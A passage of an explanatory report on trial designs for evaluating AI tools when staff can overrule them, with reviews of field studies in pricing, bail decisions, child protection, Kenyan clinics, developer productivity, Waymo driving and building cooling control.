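In a stepped-wedge trial, every site begins without the AI, and a random draw decides when each one starts using it. Each month, the analyst compares sites that have started with sites that are still waiting, which separates the AI's effect from changes over time. The design suits a staged deployment because every site eventually gets the AI and they don't all have to start at once. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, the protocol for a trial across Brazilian cities, gives both reasons for using it. UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, chose the design for its trial of ambient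 AI in clinical practice because it could not practically give the software to all its providers at once, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*.

Overrides here usually mean that a site starts late or drops out. Few sites may share a start date, so losing one can matter. *WIse CHoices in the ICU (WICH‐ICU)* describes a Swedish trial, without AI, in which 37 intensive care units were to adopt a set of measures on ten randomly assigned schedules, with three or four units on each. One unit withdrew after the draw, which removed a quarter or a third of the units on its schedule. Late starts also cause bias if sites postpone the AI because they are short of staff. An analyst who used the actual start dates would then credit the AI with the benefits of a full team, so the comparison should use the assigned dates.

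Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge", which also takes the AI away from some people at random dates and includes groups that always or never have it. Comparing these groups on the same date gives four effects:

- The global effect compares people who have always had the AI with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people using it for the first time with people who have never had it.
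- The habituation effect compares long-time users with first-time users.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it.

The skilling effect matters when operators override a rollout. A shop that withdraws the AI after six months may not return to its old standard of service if employees have lost some of their skill by then. A standard stepped-wedge trial cannot measure this, because nobody in it stops using the AI once they have started.

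The double wedge needs many decision-makers. In one set of simulations, Wang and Baiocchi modelled users who grow more reliant on the algorithm over time. They compared the double wedge's total error, from bias and chance together, with that of randomising cases. The double wedge had the lower error only with more than about 175 decision-makers if past use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 if it had a weak one. The median trial in their review had 89. With few decision-makers, randomising cases may still give the more accurate estimate of the global effect despite its bias, but it offers no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects.

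### A prompt instead of an order

An organisation often can't order people to use an AI, and sometimes shouldn't. It can still run an encouragement design, which randomises a suggestion to use the AI but leaves people free to ignore it. At the refund desk, the AI would be available for every request, and a randomly chosen half of the requests would open with a message suggesting its use.

The difference in outcomes between the two halves is the effect of the prompt. *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) calls the difference in AI use between the halves the compliance rate. Dividing the prompt's effect by this rate gives the complier effect, which here is the AI's effect on requests where the prompt changed whether staff used it. The design still works when there are overrides, but each one lowers the compliance rate and makes the estimate less precise. The exclusion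 assumption also has to hold for the prompt. A message such as "check this one carefully with the AI" could violate it by making staff more careful even if they never open the AI.

The shop can learn more by testing two strengths of prompt. Suppose staff use the AI on 10% of requests without a prompt, 30% with a short message and 60% when a team leader also asks them to. Compared with no prompt, the message reduces harm by 0.4 percentage points and the stronger prompt by 0.7. If everyone persuaded by the message would also respond to the stronger prompt, the extra 0.3 points come from the extra 30% of requests. The AI therefore reduces harm by one point (0.3 / 0.3) on those requests, compared with two points (0.4 / 0.2) on the requests where the message was enough. *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* calls people who respond only to the stronger encouragement "switchers".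 The shop can use the effect among switchers to decide whether the stronger prompt is worthwhile.

Some employees may dislike being told what to do and use the AI less when prompted to use it. These are the defiers of the previous section. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) develops a method for estimating effects when they exist. It uses two differently worded prompts that move compliance and defiance in opposite directions, and assumes that the wording affects outcomes only by changing whether people use the treatment.

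### Randomising the override

None of these designs lets the AI finish requests that staff want to take over. To let it do so, the shop has to block some overrides at random.

The shop could start with refunds under €20, where a wrong refusal is easy to put right. Each time an employee tries to override the AI on one of these refunds, a random draw lets the override through with 80% probability and otherwise leaves the request with the AI. After 1,000 attempts, the AI will have finished about 200 requests that staff tried to take over. If 60 of these end in harm, the AI's estimated harm rate on such requests is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%. Based on the ordinary log alone, the rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. The estimate applies only to small refunds, and the shop would need a further assumption to extend it to large ones.

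*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop. Zalando's algorithms set prices, which category managers can replace with deeper discounts. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers restricted the first experiment to the half of the managers' proposals with the worst predicted margins relative to the algorithm's prices. It included about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. Because a higher price on one pair of boots may send customers to another pair, the researchers randomised groups of similar products instead of single ones. The second experiment covered the whole range, with about 650,000 products in eight countries.

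Blocking overrides raised profit in the first experiment but had no significant effect on average in the second. A shop that tests only the overrides it can most easily do without can expect a similar difference in results.

The managers at Zalando did not know about the first experiment, so they kept proposing discounts as usual. Refund staff, by contrast, would soon notice that their button sometimes fails, and might stop pressing it in doubtful cases. The shop, rather than the employee, would also be responsible for the blocked requests.

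Experimenters can also allow overrides for some people or products and not others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) studied the right to override at a car parts retailer, where overrides reduced profit overall but improved it for products in their growth stage. A trial of a new right must last long enough for people to start using it. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that local managers at a pharmacy chain began setting prices only two months after they were allowed to. Fifteen days were enough at Zalando because its managers were already overriding prices.

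#### Second opinions

Where blocking overrides would be too risky, the shop can randomise which overrides need a second opinion. Suppose staff override 2,000 requests and a random draw sends half of them to a colleague, who returns 300 to the AI. If the reviewed half has 285 harms and the other half has 300, the review prevented 15 harms, or five per hundred returned requests. The shop would need more than 14,000 overrides in each half to tell a difference this small from chance.

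The shop can save a lot of work by having the colleague judge every override and using the draw to decide whether her verdict counts. The analyst can then look only at the overrides the colleague would return, and compare those that were returned with those that were not. About 4,200 overrides in each half would be enough to detect the same effect. In either version, staff may override less often if they expect a colleague to check them, so the shop should track the number of attempted overrides as well as their results.

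### The operator's own decision first

An employee can also record what she would do before seeing the AI's answer, then decide again afterwards. This shows directly where the AI changed her mind, which researchers using other designs have to infer from group averages. Wang and Baiocchi found 21 trials in which people did each task first without the AI and then with it, with no randomisation.

That version is weak because a second look may improve a decision even without an AI. The shop can correct for this by asking everyone to decide twice and randomly choosing which requests get the AI's answer between the two decisions. Overrides do little harm to this design because the log shows both decisions. However, writing down a first answer takes time and may make people stick to it, so the results apply best to a desk that will keep this step after the trial. The design is most useful when the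 AI gives advice and the shop wants to know whether staff accept it in the right cases.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode randomises nothing unless it is part of a larger experiment. In medicine, where researchers also call it a silent trial, it has become a recognised step before live use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes it the second stage of deployment because old training data may not reflect the mix of patients, the variation between scans or the workflow of a real clinic. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as part of the evaluation before randomised trials, which are expensive.

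In the chest X-ray study *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the AI's findings were hidden from radiologists and other clinicians, and the researchers reviewed them afterwards. According to the paper, this removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It also means that such a study cannot measure automation bias. Similarly, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent deployment can test accuracy, speed and technical faults on incoming cases, but it can't directly establish whether the AI saves pathologists time.

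Shadow mode records what the AI would have done without acting on it, so staff have nothing to override and overrides can't distort the data. But the data lack the outcomes of the AI's actions. If the AI holds conversations, the record also becomes unreliable after the first message, because the customer is replying to a staff member's message instead of the AI's. Shadow mode is best for finding faults before anyone depends on the system, and for recording the AI's answers in the comparison group of a trial.

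### A minimum log for each override

All of these analyses depend on records that staff make at the time. For each override, the shop should keep at least the following, together with the assignment Z:

| Record | Example | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32, after the AI's third message | Separates what happened before the override from what happened after |
| Person | Employee 17 | Shows whether a few people make most of the overrides |
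| Information seen | Order history and the AI's draft | Shows how the AI could have influenced the employee |
| Reason | "Warehouse flood, AI unaware" | Distinguishes a fault in the AI from caution or an alert |
| AI output | Refuse, "outside return period" | Preserves the decision that the override replaced |
| Action taken | Paid in full | Gives the treatment received, D |
| Later outcome | No complaint within seven days | Gives Y, measured in the same way as for other requests |

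Employees should choose the reason for an override before they know the outcome, preferably from a short list with room for a comment. The log should include override attempts that the shop blocked or a colleague reversed. It should also include which of the other requests an employee looked at and left alone, since otherwise approval looks the same as inattention.

### The cost in sample size

Overrides multiply the sample needed to detect an effect by about 1/p², where p is again the share of the AI's requests that staff leave to it. Suppose the AI would reduce harm from 10% to 9% on every kind of request. Without overrides, the shop needs about 14,000 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. It needs 1.56 times as many, or about 22,000, if staff override 20% of the AI's requests, and four times as many, or 56,000, if they override half.

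Compliance can vary widely even within one study. *Nested Instrumental Variables Analysis* (2024) reports rates of 50.9%, 82.6% and 96.0% at three sites of a clinical trial. By the same arithmetic, these sites would need samples about 3.9, 1.5 and 1.1 times as large as under full compliance, so a planner who relied on the best site's rate would get far too small a sample at the worst site.

The formula assumes a constant effect, which is doubtful when staff choose the cases. Suppose the AI reduces harm by one point on easy requests, which make up 80% of the total, but raises it by three points on hard ones. Without overrides, the average reduction is 0.2 points. If staff take over all the hard requests, the average reduction rises to 0.8 points, and the shop needs one sixteenth of the sample it would need without overrides. If the AI would instead reduce harm on hard requests by five points,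 the same overrides cut the average reduction from 1.8 points to 0.8. The shop then needs about five times the sample it would need without overrides, rather than the 1.56 times calculated from the formula.

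## What have field trials of AI advice found when people could overrule it?

Field trials of AI advice usually randomise who sees the advice and let people overrule it. They measure the combined effect of the advice and how people respond to it. They don't directly measure whether the overrides were good decisions, because the overrides weren't randomised. Researchers have had to judge those in other ways, and their findings differ between settings. Merchants at a car parts retailer lost money by overriding a data-driven tool, whereas social workers who often disregarded a risk score seem to have made better choices with the score than without it.

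### Merchants and price managers

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* is one of the more direct tests because its treatment was the right to override. Any difference in profit is therefore the effect of having that right. Overrides reduced profit overall but raised it for products in their growth stage.

Merchants may know things the tool has no data on, which could explain the exception. When a product's sales are still growing, its short sales history is a poor guide to next month's sales, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is probably more useful. An established product has years of sales data, and a merchant who overrules the tool may just be reacting to a few unusual weeks.

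The trial measures the value of the merchants' overrides as a whole. It can't show which individual overrides were worth making, or what would happen if merchants overrode less often. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues came closer to answering these questions at Zalando by blocking price managers' discounts. Their two experiments, described above, suggest that overrides were roughly neutral overall but costly in the cases that already looked bad on the algorithm's figures.

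Both trials had a clear measure of success, and both firms could let the algorithm's decision stand. Courts and child protection agencies usually can't, so researchers there have had to estimate how the algorithm would have performed alone.

### The judge, the score and the two together

The bail trial in Dane County randomised whether the judge saw a risk score. The judge could release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or demand cash bail. The score came with a recommendation of one or the other, so disagreements are easy to count. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives these figures from interim data on 1,891 cases:

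| Decision and recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour release | 510 | 543 |
| Both favour cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge releases, score recommends bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge sets bail, score recommends release | 89 | 70 |
| Share of cases in disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the score reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). The judge did not become harsher or more lenient overall, imposing cash bail on 25.2% of people without the score and 25.6% with it. When the judge overruled the recommendation, it was usually to release someone.

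#### Measuring errors that nobody can see

The researchers counted it as an error if the judge released someone who went on to miss a court date or commit a crime, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble if released. Court records show only the first kind of error, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in the second kind of error without knowing its level. Take missed court dates. The people who would attend court if released fall into two sets: those the judge released, and those from whom the judge needlessly demanded bail. Their total share should be the same in both groups, because a draw formed the groups. If the judge with the score released two more such people per hundred cases, there must be two fewer needless bail decisions per hundred. In general:

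change in errors = change in (released and caused trouble) − change in (released and caused no trouble)

Both terms on the right come from people who were released, so both are in the records. The researchers found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also looked separately at cases where the score recommended bail and cases where it recommended release, and found that having the score did not noticeably improve the judge's choice of when to depart from its recommendation.

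#### How the score would have done alone

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, but we can still infer a good deal from the table about how that would have gone. The judge without the score and the score alone would differ in only 284 cases. In 195 of them the judge released someone against the recommendation, so the outcome is known, and only the other 89 are uncertain.

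Suppose, to use an invented number, that 20 of the 195 people committed a new violent crime. The judge was then right about 175 of them and the score about 20, so the judge leads by 155 cases. Even if the score were right in all 89 uncertain cases, the judge would still lead by 66 cases, or about 7 percentage points. The actual analysis uses both groups to tighten such limits and allows for chance. It found that the score alone would make significantly more errors than the judge on violent crime, mostly by recommending bail for people who did not need it.

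This result depends heavily on treating the two errors as equally bad. Only 5% of the cases led to a new violent crime, so any decision-maker who releases more people will tend to look more accurate. The researchers therefore varied the weight given to each error. On violent crime, the evidence favours the judge as long as a needless bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. If the release is more than about three times as bad as the needless bail, the data are inconclusive.

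On missed court dates, the judge does better only if a needless bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. According to the paper's introduction, the judge has a significant advantage on missed dates even when the two errors are weighted equally, which is hard to reconcile with that threshold.

The trial involved only one judge, so it can't show how other judges would use the score. *Triage Score* (2026) applies a related framework to a separate randomised trial of the same instrument in Utah. It again compares people alone, people with the algorithm and the algorithm alone.

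### Better decisions without following the score

Teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they choose about 30%. In a 17-month trial that began in November 2020, a random draw for each household decided whether the team could see a risk score for its children. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts, mainly from the family's past contact with the agency, how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tracked the 4,681 children through hospital records.

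Teams noted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, but they did not obviously follow it. Children with high scores were hardly more likely to be investigated than children with low scores, and access to the tool changed this very little. The tool gave no recommendation, so there is no official override rate, but teams did not investigate most of the highest-scoring children.

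Children still did better when the team had the score. The main outcome, an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that only just excludes zero (p = 0.046). Admissions involving an injury fell by 21% (p = 0.068). For comparison, children the agency placed in foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children.

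The evidence is only suggestive. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. A simpler count of the visits gives a result in the same direction (p = 0.100).

#### How an ignored score could help

Grimon and Mills argue that the teams became better at choosing whom to investigate. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. The agency investigated none of these children, with or without the score, so the difference probably reflects better selection. Among children the teams did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose by about five percentage points, from 6%, when the team had seen the score.

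When the score was available, the teams' discussion notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words about timing and change, such as "new" or "prior". The score may have helped by saving teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for what was different this time. The benefits were concentrated in referrals where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, the discussion was long or the child had recently been in hospital.

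An analysis that counts only followed advice as treatment would have two problems here. Access to the score barely changed the rate at which teams investigated high-scoring children, so estimating a complier effect would mean dividing by almost zero. The exclusion assumption would also fail, because the score seems to have changed how teams thought about cases whether or not they followed it. Grimon and Mills instead define treatment as consulting the score. Dividing 0.05 by 0.73 then gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations where teams used it.

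#### Would the score have done better alone?

Among children with the top score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams that saw the top score and still decided not to investigate were apparently choosing children who were fairly safe. A rule forcing teams to investigate every child with a high score would therefore have gained little and used up investigations that other children needed.

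The law ruled out a trial group in which the score alone decided whom to investigate. For example, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened under a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. For children the teams investigated but who fell outside the rule, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For children who would have been investigated only under the rule, they tried a range of possible benefits.

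Teams with the score still did slightly better than the rule at realistic values for the benefits, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper's abstract goes further, concluding that people with the score "would outperform" automation. That may be right, since the assumptions favor the rule, but the trial can't confirm it.

The rule would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided workers did, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm. The evidence that the tool reduced gaps in children's health is weaker. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant reduction, but that result came from a fault in how the statistical software handled the test, and the corrected estimates are not distinguishable from zero.

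### Ignored warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health's tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then leave the decision unchanged. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate.

Penda could calculate the same rate for the control group, where the tool ran silently. In early 2025, it was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were making the changes they called for little more often than clinicians who saw none. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

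In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, outside doctors judged the quality of care from the notes of 5,666 visits, without knowing which group each visit came from. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). During the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3%, and its confidence interval included zero.

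Fewer overrides may well explain part of the improvement. But Penda did not randomise the coaching, and the software fix, changes to the warning thresholds and growing familiarity with the tool all came at around the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The result for the main period is the combined effect of an AI tool and a management campaign to make people heed it. A clinic that installed the tool without such a campaign might see something closer to the first month's result.

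#### Better notes or healthier patients?

The doctors who assessed the visits saw only the written record. Because the tool comments on gaps in that record, some of the measured gain could come from better notes. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, funded the study and selected these doctors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not significant.

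In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two clinics in Nigeria. The workers drafted a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan or leave it. Both versions were recorded, so the researchers could see which suggestions the workers accepted or ignored. To avoid relying on notes alone, the researchers had a doctor at the clinic examine and treat the same patient, and assess the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced. They also ran laboratory tests for common conditions.

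A later, smaller trial of Penda's tool used expert-judged treatment failure as its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports results for 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

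WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, and the decrease appears only after adjustment. Because a modest adjustment reversed the direction of the result, it is safest to treat the effect as unknown. However, a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, as in the earlier study.

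Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's co-authors, told WEMU that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. By a simple calculation that ignores similarities between patients of the same clinician, a trial of that size could detect a fall of about a tenth in failures. Overrides make a difference harder to detect, as explained above. The control group may also have done better than usual, because the trial began four days after the first study ended, at the same chain of clinics, and some control clinicians may have already learned from using the tool.

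### When did overrides help, and when did they hurt?

Much of the difference between these trials seems to come from what people knew that the algorithm did not. In Colorado, the score left out the current allegation, so the social workers always had something important to add and knew exactly what it was. The partner agency had deliberately kept the score narrow, and Grimon and Mills think this helped workers judge when to rely on it. A merchant with a growing product may have been in a similar position.

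At Penda, errors were more common in visits where clinicians left a warning unresolved. Doctors found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red signal for treatment, against 33.6% of those that ended with a green one. For diagnosis, the figures were 46.2% and 20.5%. These comparisons show that the warnings contained information the clinicians could have used. They don't prove that ignoring the warnings caused the errors, since clinicians may have left warnings unresolved in the most difficult cases.

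For decisions about which tests to order, however, the error rate was about 30% whichever colour the tool showed. A clinician who ignored a red warning about tests would therefore have lost little, at least by the reviewing doctors' standards. An organisation that tries to reduce all overrides would push staff to follow these warnings along with the useful ones. It would do better to check each kind of warning against outcomes before trying to reduce overrides.

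Individual deaths can make overrides look more harmful than averages do. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports two deaths during the first Penda study that reviewers thought might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. In one case, clinicians had ignored several red alerts. These deaths are a good reason to investigate how clinicians handle red alerts, but they don't show how often ignoring one is harmful, because nobody investigates when a patient recovers after an ignored alert.

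None of the trials in courts, child protection or clinics randomised individual overrides, so the claim that human judgement improved on the algorithm rests on careful bounds and assumptions. The two commercial trials tested the right to override more directly, and neither found that it raised profit overall. But profit is an easier target than child safety or justice, because a price manager who overrides the algorithm doesn't have to satisfy the law or weigh one family's interests against another's.

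### Did people overrule the AI less over time?

At Penda they did, though there is little evidence that they would have without pressure from management. An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct feedback they could have acted on.

The left-in-red rate counts visits rather than warnings, so it also falls when clinicians trigger fewer warnings. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red signal gradually fell from 45% to 35%, so some of the decline in unresolved warnings came from clinicians learning to avoid the errors. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red, which means that up to about 80% or 90% of those that began in red stayed there. By the end, the figure was at most 57%. This is a large improvement, but clinicians may still have ignored many warnings.

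Clinicians also varied widely around the average. The best at resolving warnings went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving almost none. The worst improved little and slipped back towards the end, and the researchers suspect they had lost interest in the tool altogether. The active campaign lasted only seven weeks, so the study can't show whether the clinicians who improved kept up their new habits once the coaching stopped.

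In Colorado, the benefit of the score was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial. It disappeared in the last quarter, perhaps because too little time was left for hospital visits to show up in the data. Supervisors interviewed at the end still remembered that the score only summarised a family's history, which suggests that they had not come to rely on it blindly. But the quarterly estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gradual change.

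### Developers who would not work without AI

Software developers' growing reliance on AI has made experiments harder to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explained in February why it was changing its study of developer productivity. In the study, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one.

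In the first round, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The second round began in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first round. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these later estimates unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

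These developers overruled the experiment by withholding tasks before they could be assigned. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 26%. If she withholds half of the tasks where AI helps most, the average saving among the remaining 80 is only 20%. An intention-to-treat analysis can't correct this, because the withheld tasks were never assigned and do not appear in the data. An employee at the refund desk would create the same problem by quietly handling certain requests before they entered the draw.

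Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. These tasks had already been randomly assigned, so METR could at least count the missing results. If developers abandoned the longest tasks, work without AI would look quicker than it really was, and AI would look less useful.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. It believes the true effect was larger by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. The paper deliberately uses assumptions that lean high and does not present the figure as a best guess.

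Each of METR's options for a new design has a drawback. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay should persuade more people to comply, but they cost more per hour and cover less of a developer's ordinary work. Giving everyone fixed tasks stops them from choosing what to submit, but makes the study less realistic. Randomising by developer instead of by task would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks. However, half the developers would have to give up AI completely, so even more might refuse to join, and the study would have less power to detect an effect. METR also plans to use surveys and records of how developers work, which avoid these refusals but lack the protection of random assignment.

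## What changes when the AI acts and the operator can only interrupt it?

An operator can reject an AI's advice before it affects anyone. When the AI acts on its own, she often cannot step in until it has begun. If she interrupts it, nobody can record the outcome it would have reached.

When an operator rejects an AI's advice, the outcome of following it is also unknown, but the log contains the AI's whole answer. In Dane County, researchers could count how often the judge departed from the recommendation. If an employee at the refund desk takes over a chat after the AI's third message, researchers may not be able to tell from the log whether the AI would have refused the refund, because it might have corrected its mistake in the fourth message.

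Like other overrides, interruptions cluster in the difficult cases, so the missing outcomes are likely to be worse than the recorded ones.

### Counting only completed runs

Suppose the AI starts 1,000 refund chats, and 50 of them would end in harm if nobody intervened. Supervisors stop 100 chats, including 40 of those 50. Of the 900 chats that run to the end, 10 end in harm, a rate of 1.1%. The AI working alone would have caused harm in 5% of all chats.

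The shop then trains its supervisors. They still stop 100 chats, but now catch 48 of the 50 dangerous ones. Only two of the completed chats, or 0.2%, cause harm, so the AI looks five times safer than before even though it hasn't changed. If the shop used this figure to decide when it could do without supervisors, better supervision would make removing them look safer.

Counting every interruption as a failure gives 11% before the training and 10.2% after it, which is too high. To get an estimate closer to 5%, the shop needs to know something about how the interrupted chats would have ended.

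### Simulating what would have happened

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, tried to reconstruct these missing outcomes for its 2019 tests around Phoenix, Arizona, in which trained drivers sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports every contact with another road user or object over 6.1 million miles, and the contacts that a simulation predicted would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The figures include 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel, some of them driven in 2020.

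| Type of event | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 18 | 29 |
| Severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 |
| Rear-end collisions | 14 | 2 |
| Angled collisions, typical of junctions | 1 | 14 |

A log of only the actual contacts would leave out five of the eight most severe events and make being hit from behind look like the cars' main problem. A safety driver can brake for a car that turns across her path but can do little about one approaching from behind. This probably explains why the junction collisions appear almost entirely in the simulation.

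#### How the reconstruction worked

After each takeover, Waymo gave its driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the driver stepped in, and simulated the next few seconds. It then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else on the road.

An overlap between vehicles in the simulation did not automatically count as a collision. Schwall and colleagues imagine a Waymo that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. The vehicle behind has no reason to brake, so its recorded path may run through the simulated Waymo, which is still slowing down. If the real Waymo had kept slowing, the driver behind would probably have slowed down too.

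In such cases, Waymo replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions. It had calibrated the model on data from real collisions and near-collisions. If the vehicles still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from their speed and the angle of impact.

The simulations used the software that was running in the car at the time. Waymo had newer software, but its engineers had used these same takeovers to improve it, so good results on them would have been misleading.

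#### How much depends on the simulator

The models gave a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary and are sometimes distracted. Schwall and colleagues therefore warn that some simulated collisions would not have happened, and that some takeovers that looked harmless in simulation might have prevented a real collision.

The outcome of one of the eight most severe events depended on an assumption about how the other driver would behave. A car was coming towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. A driver who braked or swerved in time would have avoided the collision.

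The harmless cases also matter because there were so many of them. The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers, and 27 takeovers led to a new simulated contact, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers in total. If the simulation had wrongly shown no contact in one takeover in a thousand, it would have missed at least 27 contacts, about as many as it found. The true error rate may be much lower, because only a tiny fraction of takeovers were for safety reasons, but an error this rare would be easy to overlook.

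Waymo also tested the simulator against real driving. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it used closed tracks to check, for example, that a real car braked as hard as the simulated one. Such tests help check how the simulator models the car, but it is harder to check how another driver would have behaved in an emergency that never occurred. Waymo considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient on its own to decide whether its cars were ready.

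The method suits driving because the simulation only has to cover a few seconds. A simulated refund chat would have to generate several minutes of customer replies, each of which would change what the AI did next. The 2019 results describe that year's software, so they are poor evidence about Waymo's present cars. When a car has no safety driver, no takeover hides the outcome, but collisions that a safety driver could have prevented actually happen.

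### Alternating with the old controller

If a safe older system is still available, an operator can avoid simulation by alternating between it and the AI. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) did this with an AI from DeepMind and Google at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, a fixed set of rules had previously controlled the plant that chills water to cool the indoor air.

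The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards which actions work best. Using less energy meant a higher reward. Every five minutes, the AI chose up to 12 settings, such as the water temperature and the number of pumps to run.

#### Limits and hand-backs

The researchers and the buildings' managers gave the AI 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the results, such as the temperature of the water supplied. The AI could always obey the limits on settings by discarding any setting outside them, but to obey the limits on results, it had to predict the effect of its actions.

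At each step, the AI considered up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. It discarded those it predicted would break a limit, with an extra margin where its predictions were uncertain. It usually picked the remaining option with the lowest predicted energy use, also allowing for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it tried a promising option with a less certain prediction, to learn from the result.

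A building operator had to flip a switch before the AI could control anything. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted settings. The researchers and Trane, the company that provided the building controls, could also remove the AI from control whenever they felt uncomfortable with its choices. After they did, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

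#### What the comparison found

For about three months at each site, the AI and the old rules controlled the plant on alternate days. This resembles the switchback designs described earlier, but with a fixed schedule instead of a random one. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover because the previous controller's effects could linger. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

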